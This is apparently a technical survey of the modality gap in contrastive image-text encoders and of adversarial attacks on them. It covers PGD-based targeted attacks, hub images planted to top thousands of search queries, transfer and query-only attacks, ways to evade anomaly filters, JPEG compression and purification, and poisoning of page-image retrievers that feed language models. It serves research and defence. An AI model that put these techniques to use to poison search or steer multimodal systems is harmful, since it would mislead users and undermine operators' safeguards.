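The gap can persist in a trained model even though the contrastive loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption. The loss depends only on relative position, so it can come close to zero while the group of images is still far from the group of captions. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain how training reaches such a solution in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*

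During training, the loss distributes a total weight of 1 from each image over the captions in the batch, with more weight on closer captions. Let $S_i$ be the total weight that caption $i$ receives from all the images. If $S_i$ is above 1, the loss pushes the caption away from the images, and if it is below 1, the loss pulls the caption toward them. Suppose the images and captions form two clusters, each much smaller than the distance between them. The captions on the side facing the images then receive slightly more than 1 and move away from the images, while those on the far side receive slightly less and move closer. The first theorem states that early training therefore flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap.

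The second theorem describes what happens next, assuming that both clusters are completely flat along some direction and that every image and every caption receives a total weight of exactly 1 from then on. The pull and the push along that direction then cancel, so training can no longer move either cluster along it. Training brings images and captions together in all other directions, so in the end the same vector, perpendicular to both clusters, separates every image from its caption.

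To check the starting condition, Chowers and colleagues initialised a version of CLIP 50 times and embedded 5,000 images and texts from Flickr30K. Distances among the images and among the texts were much smaller than the distance between the two groups, as the first theorem requires. The evidence for equal weights is weaker because it comes from simulations that moved the embeddings freely, whereas real training can move them only by changing encoder parameters that all the images or all the captions share. In several trained models, the gap is nearly perpendicular to the embeddings.

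### Other explanations of the gap

A gap can form even when both encoders start in the same cone. Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models on COCO, one from ordinary random weights and one after rotating the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. The distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second, so removing the initial gap only made the final one smaller.

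In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) also removed the difference between modalities. They gave two small image encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match altered versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings, which had overlapped at the start, separated immediately. They attribute this separation to the loss, which compares images only with captions. A model can make mismatched pairs less similar by moving all the images away from all the captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also attributes the gap to contrastive training and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

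These results conflict with the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, in which embeddings that started without a gap never developed one, at any temperature. The most likely reason is that the simulations, which let points move freely, leave out something that happens in real networks. Their theorems may explain how a gap persists, but not every way one can form.

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap mainly to the data. A caption mentions only a few of a picture's details, and the image encoder cannot predict which ones. The researchers varied how many attributes the captions of synthetic digits mentioned, left the pictures unchanged, and concluded that the imbalance of information between pictures and captions drives the gap. Chowers and colleagues object that if two pictures share one caption, the loss is still lowest when all three embeddings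 coincide. This objection is weak because, by their own account, training stops before reaching the lowest possible loss.

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes of the gap, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training, and notes that most researchers tested their explanations on only a few data pairs. The evidence is most consistent for temperature. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, values of 0.1 and 1 closed the gap or greatly reduced it, while the lowest values, including CLIP's own 0.01, did not.

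### The gap and sensitivity to noise

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that an item's nearest neighbour in the other modality stays the same after random noise moves that modality's embeddings. They prove that moving the query along the gap between the modalities, toward the other modality, increases this probability if the gap is perpendicular to the embeddings. They assume that the noise has mean zero and is equally strong and uncorrelated in all directions.

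A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the horizontal direction carries meaning and the vertical direction is the gap. Two captions lie at (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), and a picture at (0.1, 0.8) is closer to the first. Noise moves the captions sideways and also up and down. The vertical movement tilts the boundary between them, and the tilt matters more the higher the picture lies. With a noise level of 0.05 per coordinate, the formula in the proof gives a probability of about 15% that the picture's nearest caption changes. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, the probability falls to 2%, and with no gap it is practically zero.

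A companion theorem shows that shifting all the captions by the same vector, perpendicular to the differences between them, leaves every picture's nearest caption unchanged. This suggests a correction that needs no retraining. It starts with the gap, which is the vector between the centres of the picture and caption embeddings, removes any part that lies along the captions' main directions of variation, and shifts the captions by the remainder. Across several models, this made classification and question answering more stable under noise without lowering accuracy. It also helped when the embeddings were rounded to save space and when the captions were reworded, although rewording breaks the theorem's assumptions. The exactly perpendicular part of the gap can be small. A looser version of the correction removes more of the gap, and on ImageNet and COCO it lowered accuracy by less than one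 percentage point while raising stability by up to about ten.

Other attempts to close the gap after training have been less successful. Schrodi and colleagues deleted the few dimensions that separate images from texts, and performance fell. Across 98 models, they found that those with a larger gap performed slightly better, but the relationship reversed when they controlled for factors such as model size. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites work in which closing the gap improved retrieval in particular, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single consequence or remedy applies to every task.

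These results do not provide a defence against adversarial attacks. The robustness theorem covers random noise on embeddings, whereas an attacker makes worst-case changes to pixels. For the single neuron above, the worst-case change was 388 times as large as the typical random one, so a model can be stable under noise and still easy to attack. The correction also cannot protect image-to-text retrieval from an altered query image, because it does not change which caption is nearest to any image embedding, including one produced by an attack. If the altered image is in the gallery, a shift can help only if the attack moved the image's embedding along the gap, which some attacks do.

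### Can an attacker steer an untrained encoder?

The two bodies of theory point in different directions for an encoder that has had no training. What follows is inference.

An encoder without a cone would be easy to steer. One example is an encoder with 512 outputs, each a random neuron like the one at the start but with normally distributed weights. At a budget of 8/255, the worst-case change per output is then 9.7 instead of 12.2, because many of the weights are close to zero. For a picture with typical pixel values of 0.5, the embedding has a length of about 11.3 before scaling. Because there are so many more pixels than outputs, an attacker can move the embedding by about 9.7 in any direction, which turns it by up to 59 degrees. At a budget of 2/255, the attacker can turn it by about 12 degrees. If the picture's embedding starts at right angles to a caption's, the larger budget could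 raise their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.86.

Real encoders have many non-linear layers, so their outputs lie in a cone. If the image and caption cones are both narrow, the starting distance of 1.19 that Liang and colleagues measured corresponds to a similarity of about 0.3 between any picture and any caption. To bring a picture close to a chosen caption, an attacker would have to push it out of the image cone. Ordinary pictures and random noise stay inside the cone, but nobody has optimised them to escape it. The theorem that rules out escape for every input applies only to encoders deeper than any that people build.

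An attack may therefore be unable to reach high target alignment with a chosen caption but could still succeed by rank. In text-to-image retrieval, all the other pictures in the narrow cone have almost the same similarity with the caption, so raising one picture's similarity from 0.30 to 0.35 might be enough to rank it first. In image-to-text retrieval, the order depends on small differences between captions that are also crowded together. A small movement could reverse many of these differences, but bringing one caption ahead of all the rest is harder than reversing a single pair. Liang and colleagues and Chowers and colleagues measured untrained encoders but did not attack them.

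## Experiments that steer one image toward a chosen text

An attacker who has a trained encoder's weights can easily alter almost any picture so that the encoder places it closer to an arbitrary caption than it usually places real pictures to their own captions. The effect on systems built on the encoder is much less consistent. Altered pictures that fool a fixed-label classifier every time often fail in captioning and retrieval.

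### The basic attack

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, tested the simplest version of this attack on two encoders that extend CLIP to other kinds of input. ImageBind handles six kinds, including sound and thermal images, and AudioCLIP adds sound to a ResNet version of CLIP. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random target label, written as "A photo of a ...". They then used up to 7,500 steps of PGD to move the image's embedding as close to the target's as the perturbation budget allowed. The attack succeeded if the target was the label nearest to the altered image in the embedding space.

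| Budget | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: target alignment | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Real photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 with their own labels in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. Changing each colour value in a picture by at most one step out of 255 could make it about twice as similar to a random label as real photographs are to their correct ones. Real pairs score low because of the modality gap, which keeps even a well-matched picture and caption far apart.

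These results show that the weakness exists when an attacker has full access to the encoder. They do not show how often real systems are exposed, which depends on the encoders those systems run, how they process uploaded images and who attacks them. They also do not show that pre-training caused the weakness. Both encoders build on pre-trained CLIP networks, and neither this study nor the later ones that refined the attack tested an untrained copy of the same network for comparison.

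Zhang, Jha and colleagues also tried their pictures on encoders other than the one they had attacked, at a budget of 16/255. Pictures built on ImageBind fooled a Vision Transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, in 100% of cases, and pictures built on that OpenCLIP model fooled ImageBind just as often. Between AudioCLIP and a ResNet version of OpenCLIP, success was 92% in one direction and 88% in the other. Between the Vision Transformers and the ResNets, it was 0% or 1%. The high figures are less surprising given that ImageBind's image network started out as a CLIP Vision Transformer, which makes it closely related to OpenCLIP's. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partially trained checkpoint that is probably still close to CLIP. The same pictures did not fool the fully fine-tuned version, so further training can stop an attack from transferring between related encoders,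 though it doesn't make the fine-tuned encoder any harder to attack directly.

Optimising each picture against both OpenCLIP models at once gave 100% success on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose weights are not public. Using repeated queries alone, they succeeded on 30% of pictures. Starting the search from pictures crafted using open encoders raised this to 42% and cost about a dollar per picture.

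### Aiming at a picture of the target

*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CrossFire, an attack that is meant to avoid the gap between image and text embeddings. CrossFire uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the target text, such as "A huge tiger", into a picture. PGD then changes the attacked image so that its embedding moves closer to that of the picture. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 with the generated tiger but only 0.29 with the text.

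The CrossFire experiments measured success by passing each altered picture's embedding to BindDiffusion, which generates a new image from it, and PandaGPT, which describes it in words. On 100 ImageNet pictures at 16/255, a classifier labelled 98% of CrossFire's generated images as tigers, and 87% of the descriptions mentioned one. Aligning the pictures directly with the text gave 51% and 47%. At 4/255, CrossFire reached 76% and 72%, against 48% and 36% for direct alignment.

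The test was easy because almost all of it used one target text and the classifier chose among only ten animal labels. With the two-element target "A dog is playing ball", CrossFire's success rate at 16/255 fell to 56% for images and 14% for descriptions. Dou and colleagues did not test retrieval, where the attack turned out to do far worse.

### Aiming at a concept

Someone who plants a picture in a shop's search engine may know that customers will look for handbags, but not what exactly they will type. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, built their Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA) for this situation. In place of a single target it uses a set of stand-in texts $t_1,\dots,t_n$ about the concept and a set of real pictures $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of it, and minimises

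$$1-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_j)\big)+\beta\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_i)\big\|.$$

The first sum pulls the altered picture toward all the texts at once. The second keeps it near real pictures, so that a system that screens for unusual embeddings doesn't flag it. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the second sum.

A short calculation shows why targeting several texts helps. Suppose the captions people might write about a concept have an average similarity of 0.62 with one another. An image that matches one caption perfectly then has an average similarity of 0.62 with the others, while an image aligned with the captions' average direction has an average similarity of $\sqrt{0.62}\approx 0.79$ with all of them. The attacker can aim for that direction even if no real caption points exactly that way.

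Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on three encoders (ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE) at 8/255, with 100 steps of PGD and test texts that the attacker had not seen. In classification, success meant that the altered picture received the target label. In text-to-image retrieval, it meant that the altered picture ranked first for an unseen query about the concept. XmediaNet is a labelled collection of pictures, texts and sounds. These are averages over the three encoders, with no screening:

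| Attack | Classification, XmediaNet | Classification, ImageNet | Retrieval, XmediaNet | Retrieval, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack, one text | 99.0% | 87.3% | 73.2% | 19.8% |
| CrossFire | 38.3% | 31.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PTA | 99.4% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 63.0% |

Overall, PTA reached 98.3% in classification and 77.7% in retrieval, compared with 93.2% and 46.5% for the basic attack. Choosing a better single text barely helped. For three common concepts on ImageBind and COCO, a random caption gave 14.1% and the most central of 5,000 captions gave 18.1%, while PTA reached 49.0%.

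CrossFire may score zero in retrieval because it moves the altered image close to real images of the target, which match the query about as well, so the altered image has no advantage over them. Aligning the altered image with text moves it away from those images and toward the query itself.

A picture whose embedding lies far from those of other pictures is also easier to detect. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added a filter that removes pictures with unusual embeddings, the basic attack fell to 20.0% in classification and 14.8% in retrieval. PTA, now with its second sum included, still reached 84.2% and 61.8%.

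In these tests, PTA benefited from stand-in texts that came from the same dataset or category as the test texts. When the stand-ins came from Flickr30K and the queries from COCO, its retrieval success on ImageBind fell from 55.8% to 43.6%. It still outperformed the basic attack, which fell from 14.1% to 4.4%.

Their transfer results differ from those of Zhang, Jha and colleagues. At 8/255, the basic attack transferred in 25% to 35% of cases between every pair of four encoders, whether or not the two shared an architecture. At twice that budget, Zhang, Jha and colleagues had found that attacks transferred either almost always or almost never. The two studies used different versions of some models and probably different test settings, so neither pattern is safe to generalise.

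### Position along the modality axis

CrossFire keeps the altered picture on the image side of the modality gap, and the basic attack pulls it toward the text side. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, asked whether this position matters when target alignment is the same. They defined the modality axis as the line from the centre of the image embeddings to the centre of the text embeddings, with $\hat g$ as the unit vector along it. With $z=f(x+\delta)$ for the altered picture's embedding and $t$ for the target's, their attack maximises

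$$z\cdot t+\lambda\,(t-z)\cdot\hat g .$$

The first term measures alignment with the target caption. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second term rewards the image for staying on the image side. Rearranging the expression gives $z\cdot(t-\lambda\hat g)$ plus a constant, so GapAttack is equivalent to the basic attack with the target caption's embedding shifted toward the images. GapAttack needs no image generator.

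The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of that shift. Sawai and Zhou chose it so that when altered pictures first reached an alignment of 0.5 with the target, their average position along the axis matched that of unaltered pictures. They found one value that put this average too low and one that put it too high, then interpolated between them. This gave $\lambda = 0.5$ for CLIP ViT-B/32 and $\lambda = 0.4$ for ImageBind. The calibration needs only the encoder, so they did not tune $\lambda$ to the systems they later attacked.

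Sawai and Zhou used a budget of 32/255, four times that of the PTA comparison and large enough for the changes to be visible in many pictures. On CLIP, they attacked 350 photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, and gave each a random target among 1,000 classes. They saved a copy of each altered picture every time its alignment first passed one of a series of levels, then fed the embeddings to ClipCap, which writes a caption from a CLIP image embedding. They counted an attack as successful if the target was among the ten classes closest to the caption. About 2% of unaltered pictures met this condition.

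Targeted classification success reached 100% with and without the new term. Adding the term to alignment raised captioning success from 44.0% to 57.4% when ClipCap was trained on COCO, and from 55.7% to 64.9% when it was trained on web captions. Replacing the modality axis with a random direction lowered success to 37.1% and 48.6%, respectively, so the choice of axis matters. Doubling $\lambda$ from its calibrated value to 1 also lowered peak success. GapAttack outperformed the strongest earlier attack in each of four captioning tests, by 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points.

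Each of these figures is the best result over all the saved levels. A real attacker who could not see the captioning system would not know which level to choose, so success in practice would probably be lower for every method. The ImageBind results avoid this problem because they compare the two attacks level by level, on 100 pictures. In each cell the first figure is for alignment alone and the second for GapAttack:

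| Target alignment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 22% / 24% | 38% / 47% | 44% / 49% | 48% / 51% | 45% / 56% |
| Image generation | 24% / 30% | 57% / 60% | 69% / 82% | 80% / 84% | 81% / 90% |
| Retrieval | 14% / 17% | 43% / 31% | 44% / 45% | 50% / 51% | 62% / 53% |

GapAttack did better at every level in captioning and image generation, though some of its leads were only two or three images. In retrieval, it did better at three of the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, tied at one and did worse at five. At 0.8, it reached 52%, compared with 63% for the other method.

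Sawai and Zhou found that a captioner trained on text embeddings was also easier to fool from the image side (72.0% against 57.4%). The captioning gain is therefore not fully explained by captioners learning from image embeddings and so coping better with vectors from the image side. Another possibility is that part of any alignment with a caption comes from the modality axis, which all captions share and which doesn't distinguish a caption about tigers from one about handbags. If GapAttack gets less of its alignment from this axis, more must come from directions specific to the target. That would explain the result for the captioner trained on text, but it also predicts better retrieval, and retrieval did not improve consistently.

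### Why fixed prompts are easier to hijack

In classification, the target is itself one of the candidates, and every rival is another short text. The altered picture's embedding can be split into a part along the target and a remainder at right angles to it: $z=a\,t+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,r$, where $a$ is the target alignment. The target beats another prompt $c$ when

$$a\,(1-t\cdot c)>\sqrt{1-a^2}\;(r\cdot c).$$

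The left side grows with $a$, and the right side shrinks to zero as $a$ approaches 1, so the attack always succeeds when alignment is high enough. In practice, modest alignment suffices. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only queries and stopped each search as soon as it fooled the classifier. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average alignment of 0.26, slightly below that of real images with their own labels.

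Matching the target sentence's embedding does not guarantee success when the gallery holds real images. In Sawai and Zhou's retrieval test, the altered picture was the query and the gallery held 1,000 photographs, one per class. The attack succeeded if the photograph of the target class ranked first. Because the target sentence was not itself in the gallery, even an embedding identical to the sentence's would only rank the photographs as an ordinary text search does, mistakes included. In Zhang, Jha and colleagues' tests, ImageBind gave real photographs their correct label 67% of the time. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that plain alignment, which peaked at 63%, was already close to the best it could do.

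This also helps explain why GapAttack did not consistently improve retrieval. ImageBind's image embeddings have similar positions along the modality axis, so moving the query along that axis changes its similarity to every photograph by nearly the same amount and barely affects their ranking. Sawai and Zhou did not test the more common threat, in which a typed query searches a gallery containing an altered picture. CrossFire scored zero in that setting, which suggests that staying on the image side could be a disadvantage there.

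When the altered image is in the gallery, the attacker also doesn't know how the query will be worded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between classification and retrieval to how much the possible texts vary. Prompts for the same class had an average similarity to one another of 0.68 to 0.72 across the three encoders. Captions about the same concept averaged about 0.62 in the only encoder with a clearly reported figure. This gap is modest, and competition from real photographs that match the query probably matters too.

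Their experiment with more varied prompts supports the idea that wording affects whether the attack succeeds. At 4/255, images built for the prompt "a photo of a ..." succeeded 99.6% of the time when the classifier used that prompt, but 80.5% of the time when it used 80 hand-written prompts, such as "a drawing of the ...". A system owner could therefore make classification somewhat harder to hijack by using more varied prompts.

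### Four ways to miss the target

The simplest failure is that the embedding never gets close enough to the target. Thermal images are a good example because they have one channel instead of the three in colour images, which gives the attacker fewer values to change. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues tried to make ImageBind confuse people with streets in thermal images, a budget of 1/255 raised success only from 32% to 39%, while 8/255 raised it to 100%. An attack's objective can also limit how close the embedding gets. When images that missed an alignment of 0.9 counted as failures, GapAttack's retrieval success fell to 2%, while plain alignment still had 57%. With $\lambda=0.4$, the embedding that maximises GapAttack's objective typically has a target alignment of only about 0.92, even without a pixel limit, so few images could be expected to pass 0.9.

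Sometimes the embedding gets close to the target, but another item in the gallery is closer still. All 100 pictures in the ImageBind test reached an alignment of 0.7 under both attacks, but 38 of them under plain alignment and 47 under GapAttack still retrieved a photograph of the wrong class first. Raising plain alignment to 0.8 produced only one more success. A larger gallery would contain more competing items, which should make this failure more common.

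The same vector can also produce different results in different downstream systems. The query-only attack fooled ImageBind's classifier 98% of the time, but its pictures never led BindDiffusion to generate an image whose most likely label was the target. Continuing to 100,000 queries raised the average alignment to 0.37 and success in image generation to 38%. With full access at 16/255, the alignment was 0.96 and image generation succeeded 64% of the time. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the generator, which turned only 42% of unaltered pictures into images with the right label.

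The extreme case is a system that does not use the attacked encoder. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attacked ordinary CLIP with a perturbation budget of up to 64/255 and showed the altered pictures to a separately trained ResNet classifier. At the largest budget, the target was among the classifier's top five guesses for only 1.3% of pictures. The classifier could recognise targets that were really present, since blending each source picture equally with a real photograph of the target raised the top-five rate by 32 percentage points. A stronger attack raised target alignment in CLIP from 0.49 to 0.63 but slightly reduced the evidence of the target in the classifier. High alignment in CLIP is therefore weak evidence that an unrelated model will recognise the target.

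Finally, ordinary image processing can remove much of the effect. Saving the altered images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, cut the basic attack's classification success from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. GapAttack's best captioning result on ImageBind fell from 56% to 35%. CrossFire seemed much more resistant, dropping only from 98% to 91% in image generation, and random rotation barely affected it. However, CrossFire used a single target and ten labels, so its figures are hard to compare with the others.

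JPEG compression is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. Zhang, Jha and colleagues added an approximation of JPEG to their optimisation, and the resulting pictures still succeeded after compression in 88% of cases on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. They also evaded a check that compares a picture's embedding before and after small alterations. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary pictures, 0.37 for the original attack and 0.78 for the JPEG-resistant version.

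A stronger form of processing uses a generative model to reconstruct each picture before it reaches the encoder. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) combined the results from several reconstructions, which reduced the basic attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero. Reconstruction does not stop every targeted attack. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested another purification method, DiffPure, on LanguageBind, the basic attack's retrieval success was 9.8%, but PTA's was 72.0%.

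## Experiments that make one image match many queries

A spammer gains more from a picture that appears in thousands of image searches than from one that appears in a single search. Zhang, Suya and colleagues altered a single picture so that, with ImageBind as the encoder, it ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions in COCO's test set. Their attack exploits hubness, a weakness that search systems have even when nobody attacks them.

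### Hubs that arise on their own

A hub is an item whose embedding is close to those of many unrelated queries. A short calculation shows where hubs lie. If the queries have embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_n$ of length one, and $c$ is their average, then an item with embedding $v$ has an average similarity with them of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot q_i = v\cdot c .$$

An item whose embedding happens to point roughly toward $c$ is fairly similar to queries of every kind, so it appears in results for queries it isn't relevant to.

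Natural hubs do limited damage. With ImageBind, the strongest natural hub in COCO ranked first for 102 queries, whereas perfect retrieval would rank each image first for five, one for each of its captions. In a search of 200 bird photographs, each relevant to about 28 queries, some ranked first for up to 100 queries.

Moving the image and text embeddings relative to each other can make hubs worse. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examined how correcting for the modality gap changes CLIP's classifications. In the least accurate setting of a linear correction, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong, and on average 67.2% of them went to five classes. It is therefore useful, after narrowing the gap to make an encoder more stable, to check whether a few items have started to match many queries.

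### Why an average is close to everything

Zhang, Suya and colleagues make a hub deliberately by averaging the embeddings of sample queries and using PGD to perturb one gallery image so that its embedding moves toward the average. The starting image can show anything, such as an advertisement. Averaging also saves computation, because the attack has one target instead of a hundred.

As with PTA's stand-in texts, the average is a good target because it is closer to the queries than they are to one another. Suppose $n$ query embeddings have an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs. The squared length of their average is then

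$$|c|^2=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n},$$

and an item that points exactly along $c$ has an average cosine of $|c|$ with the $n$ queries. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 100, this gives $\sqrt{0.505}\approx 0.71$. For new queries from the same source, the expected value is $\rho/|c|$, or about 0.70, so the attack should work almost as well on searches that the attacker has never seen.

The table gives this value for different sample sizes. The first column of results uses the illustrative 0.5, and the second uses 0.219, the average cosine that Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured between captions in ImageBind.

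| Queries averaged | Similarity with new queries, ρ = 0.5 | Similarity with new queries, ρ = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The measurements fit this simple model. The captions had an average similarity of 0.454 to their centre, and using more than 100 sample queries barely improved the attack. Targeting the single most central caption put the altered image first for only 11.8% of queries, compared with 85.1% when targeting the average.

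A similarity of 0.454 is high for ImageBind, where the modality gap keeps the average similarity between a picture and its own caption down to 0.311. PGD could not align the altered image perfectly with the centre within its pixel budget, but the image reached 0.392, so on average it was closer to a caption than the correct picture was. It still ranks below any real picture that fits a particular query unusually well.

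### One picture against 25,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues built 100 hubs for each of four encoders, using 100 random captions each time and a budget of 16/255. They added one hub at a time to the COCO gallery and searched it with all 25,000 captions. These are the average shares of queries:

| Encoder | Correct image first, no hub | Correct image first, with hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
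| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Vision Transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

One hub takes up only one place in the results, so the correct image usually drops from first to second. With ImageBind, the share of queries with the correct image in the top ten fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. The main harm is that nearly everyone sees the planted image. An attacker could push the correct images further down by uploading more hubs.

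The perturbation budget matters less here than in many other attacks. On ImageBind, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries when the budget was halved to 8/255, and raising it to 64/255 increased that figure only to 91.5%. Vulnerability also has no simple relationship to retrieval quality. AudioCLIP was the worst retriever and the hardest to attack, though its results varied widely between hubs. Like the single-target studies, this one did not test an untrained encoder for comparison.

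In these tests the sample captions came from the same set as the queries, but a real attacker might have to guess what people search for. Hubs built from the captions of a video collection, MSR-VTT, ranked first for 35.8% of COCO queries and in the top ten for 76.8%. Hubs built from descriptions of sounds ranked first for 10.6%, and those built from descriptions of birds for 4.8%. An attacker therefore needs sample captions about roughly the right subjects, but not the exact wording of the queries.

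Earlier hub attacks worked within one kind of data. Zhang, Suya and colleagues note that an attack on music recommendation by Hoedt and colleagues required access to existing natural hubs. They also note that poisoning a text search engine often takes many planted passages, whereas one image was enough here.

### When the query is also a picture

Hubs are less effective when people search with pictures. In the gallery of 200 bird photographs, a hub for ImageBind ranked first for 5.5% of the query photographs but reached the top ten for 87.7%. The figures for OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer were 4.1% and 90.7%.

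Zhang, Suya and colleagues suspect that the modality gap explains the difference. In ImageBind, two random pictures have an average similarity of 0.292, while a random picture and a random text average 0.014. A text query is far from every ordinary picture, so a hub that moves toward the texts ends up closer to them than its competitors are. A query picture, however, lies among the gallery pictures, and the correct match may be very close to it. The top-ten figures are less alarming because ten results are 5% of such a small gallery.

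### Hubs for one topic

A picture that appears for every search is easy to notice, so Zhang, Suya and colleagues also built hubs for particular topics by averaging only the queries about each topic. They defined topics in two ways, by a shared word and by grouping the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar embeddings.

Hubs for a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing that word and in the top ten for 61.7%, but almost never appeared for other queries. Hubs for a cluster ranked first for all of its captions. The difference makes sense because captions that share a word may describe very different scenes, while the captions in a cluster are close together by construction.

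Cluster hubs also ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated queries, a side effect that Zhang, Suya and colleagues call modest. But that is more than 2,000 captions, about twenty times the number for the strongest natural hub. The perfect success within clusters is partly due to the set-up, because the sample queries and test queries were apparently the same. A fairer test used cluster hubs built from other datasets' captions, with COCO captions from the same cluster as queries. These hubs ranked first for 91.1% of queries when built from MSR-VTT captions and 71.6% when built from the bird descriptions.

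### Hubs without access to the encoder

To test whether hubs work on a hidden model, Zhang, Suya and colleagues built them on three of the four encoders at once and tried them on the fourth. They also ran an attack that used only queries to the hidden encoder, up to 100,000 per hub. The table gives the share of COCO captions for which the hub reached first place or the top ten:

| Hidden encoder | Built on the other three: first / top ten | Queries only: first / top ten |
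|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% / 98.2% | 0.7% / 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP, Vision Transformer | 76.2% / 98.1% | 0.7% / 15.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.1% / 0.7% | 5.0% / 23.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% / 1.1% | 4.6% / 22.9% |

The high figures come from ImageBind and OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer, which are closely related. The failures on the other two are more surprising, because attacks with a single target label had transferred between AudioCLIP and a ResNet version of OpenCLIP in about 90% of cases. Making a hub is harder, since the image must outrank thousands of real pictures for queries about different things. In the hidden encoders, the altered pictures moved closer to the average query, but not close enough to rank first.

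Attacks using only query access worked on every encoder, though weakly. Even a 0.7% success rate means the image ranked first for 175 of 25,000 captions, more than the strongest natural hub on ImageBind. Whether 100,000 queries would be worthwhile for an attacker depends on what the service charges and whether its operators notice the attack.

The most realistic test used Pinecone's image-search application. Zhang, Suya and colleagues built their hubs on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer and added them to the bird gallery. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%, compared with a top-five rate of about 2.5% for an item placed at random. In the full-access test on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer, the hub reached the top five about twice as often (61.0%) but ranked first slightly less often (4.1%). The attack therefore worked without the weights of Pinecone's own CLIP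 variant. But this is a demonstration application with 200 pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how a hub would rank among millions.

### Defences made for natural hubs

Querybank normalisation, a standard remedy for natural hubs, keeps a bank of typical queries and penalises gallery items that match too many of them. When an item that ranks highly for queries in the bank comes first for a new query with similarity $s$, the system replaces its score with

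$$\frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta p_k}},$$

where the $p_k$ are the item's highest similarities with queries in the bank and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches everything has a large denominator and drops down the list.

The method works well against general hubs. On ImageBind, it reduced the share of queries that ranked a hub first from 85.1% to zero and restored the correct image to first place for 49.7% of queries. A faster version, which uses fewer queries per item, left hubs first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%.

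The defence does little against hubs that target a single topic. Word hubs fell only from 28.6% to 22.9% on their own queries, and cluster hubs from 100% to 95.3%. A bank of typical queries contains few about any given topic, so the penalty for matching them is small. The defence also makes cluster hubs harder to notice, because it cut how often they ranked first for unrelated queries from 8.6% to 0.1%.

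These results also depend on the system recalculating its penalties whenever somebody adds a picture. Zhang, Suya and colleagues think this takes too much computation for a large, changing gallery. If the system updates the penalties only periodically, a new hub goes unpenalized until the next update.

Altering every uploaded image gives some protection but makes ordinary retrieval less accurate. A set of changes including JPEG compression, blur and small distortions lowered ordinary recall at 1 by an average of 14.1%. Hubs optimised to survive such changes still ranked first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind, which is far below 85.1% but still high for a single image.

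### Planted document pages

Search over page images is an attractive target because many systems pass the retrieved pages to a language model to write an answer. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* tested two encoders made for page images, DSE and ColPali. DSE produces one embedding per page, while ColPali produces many and adds up the best matches.

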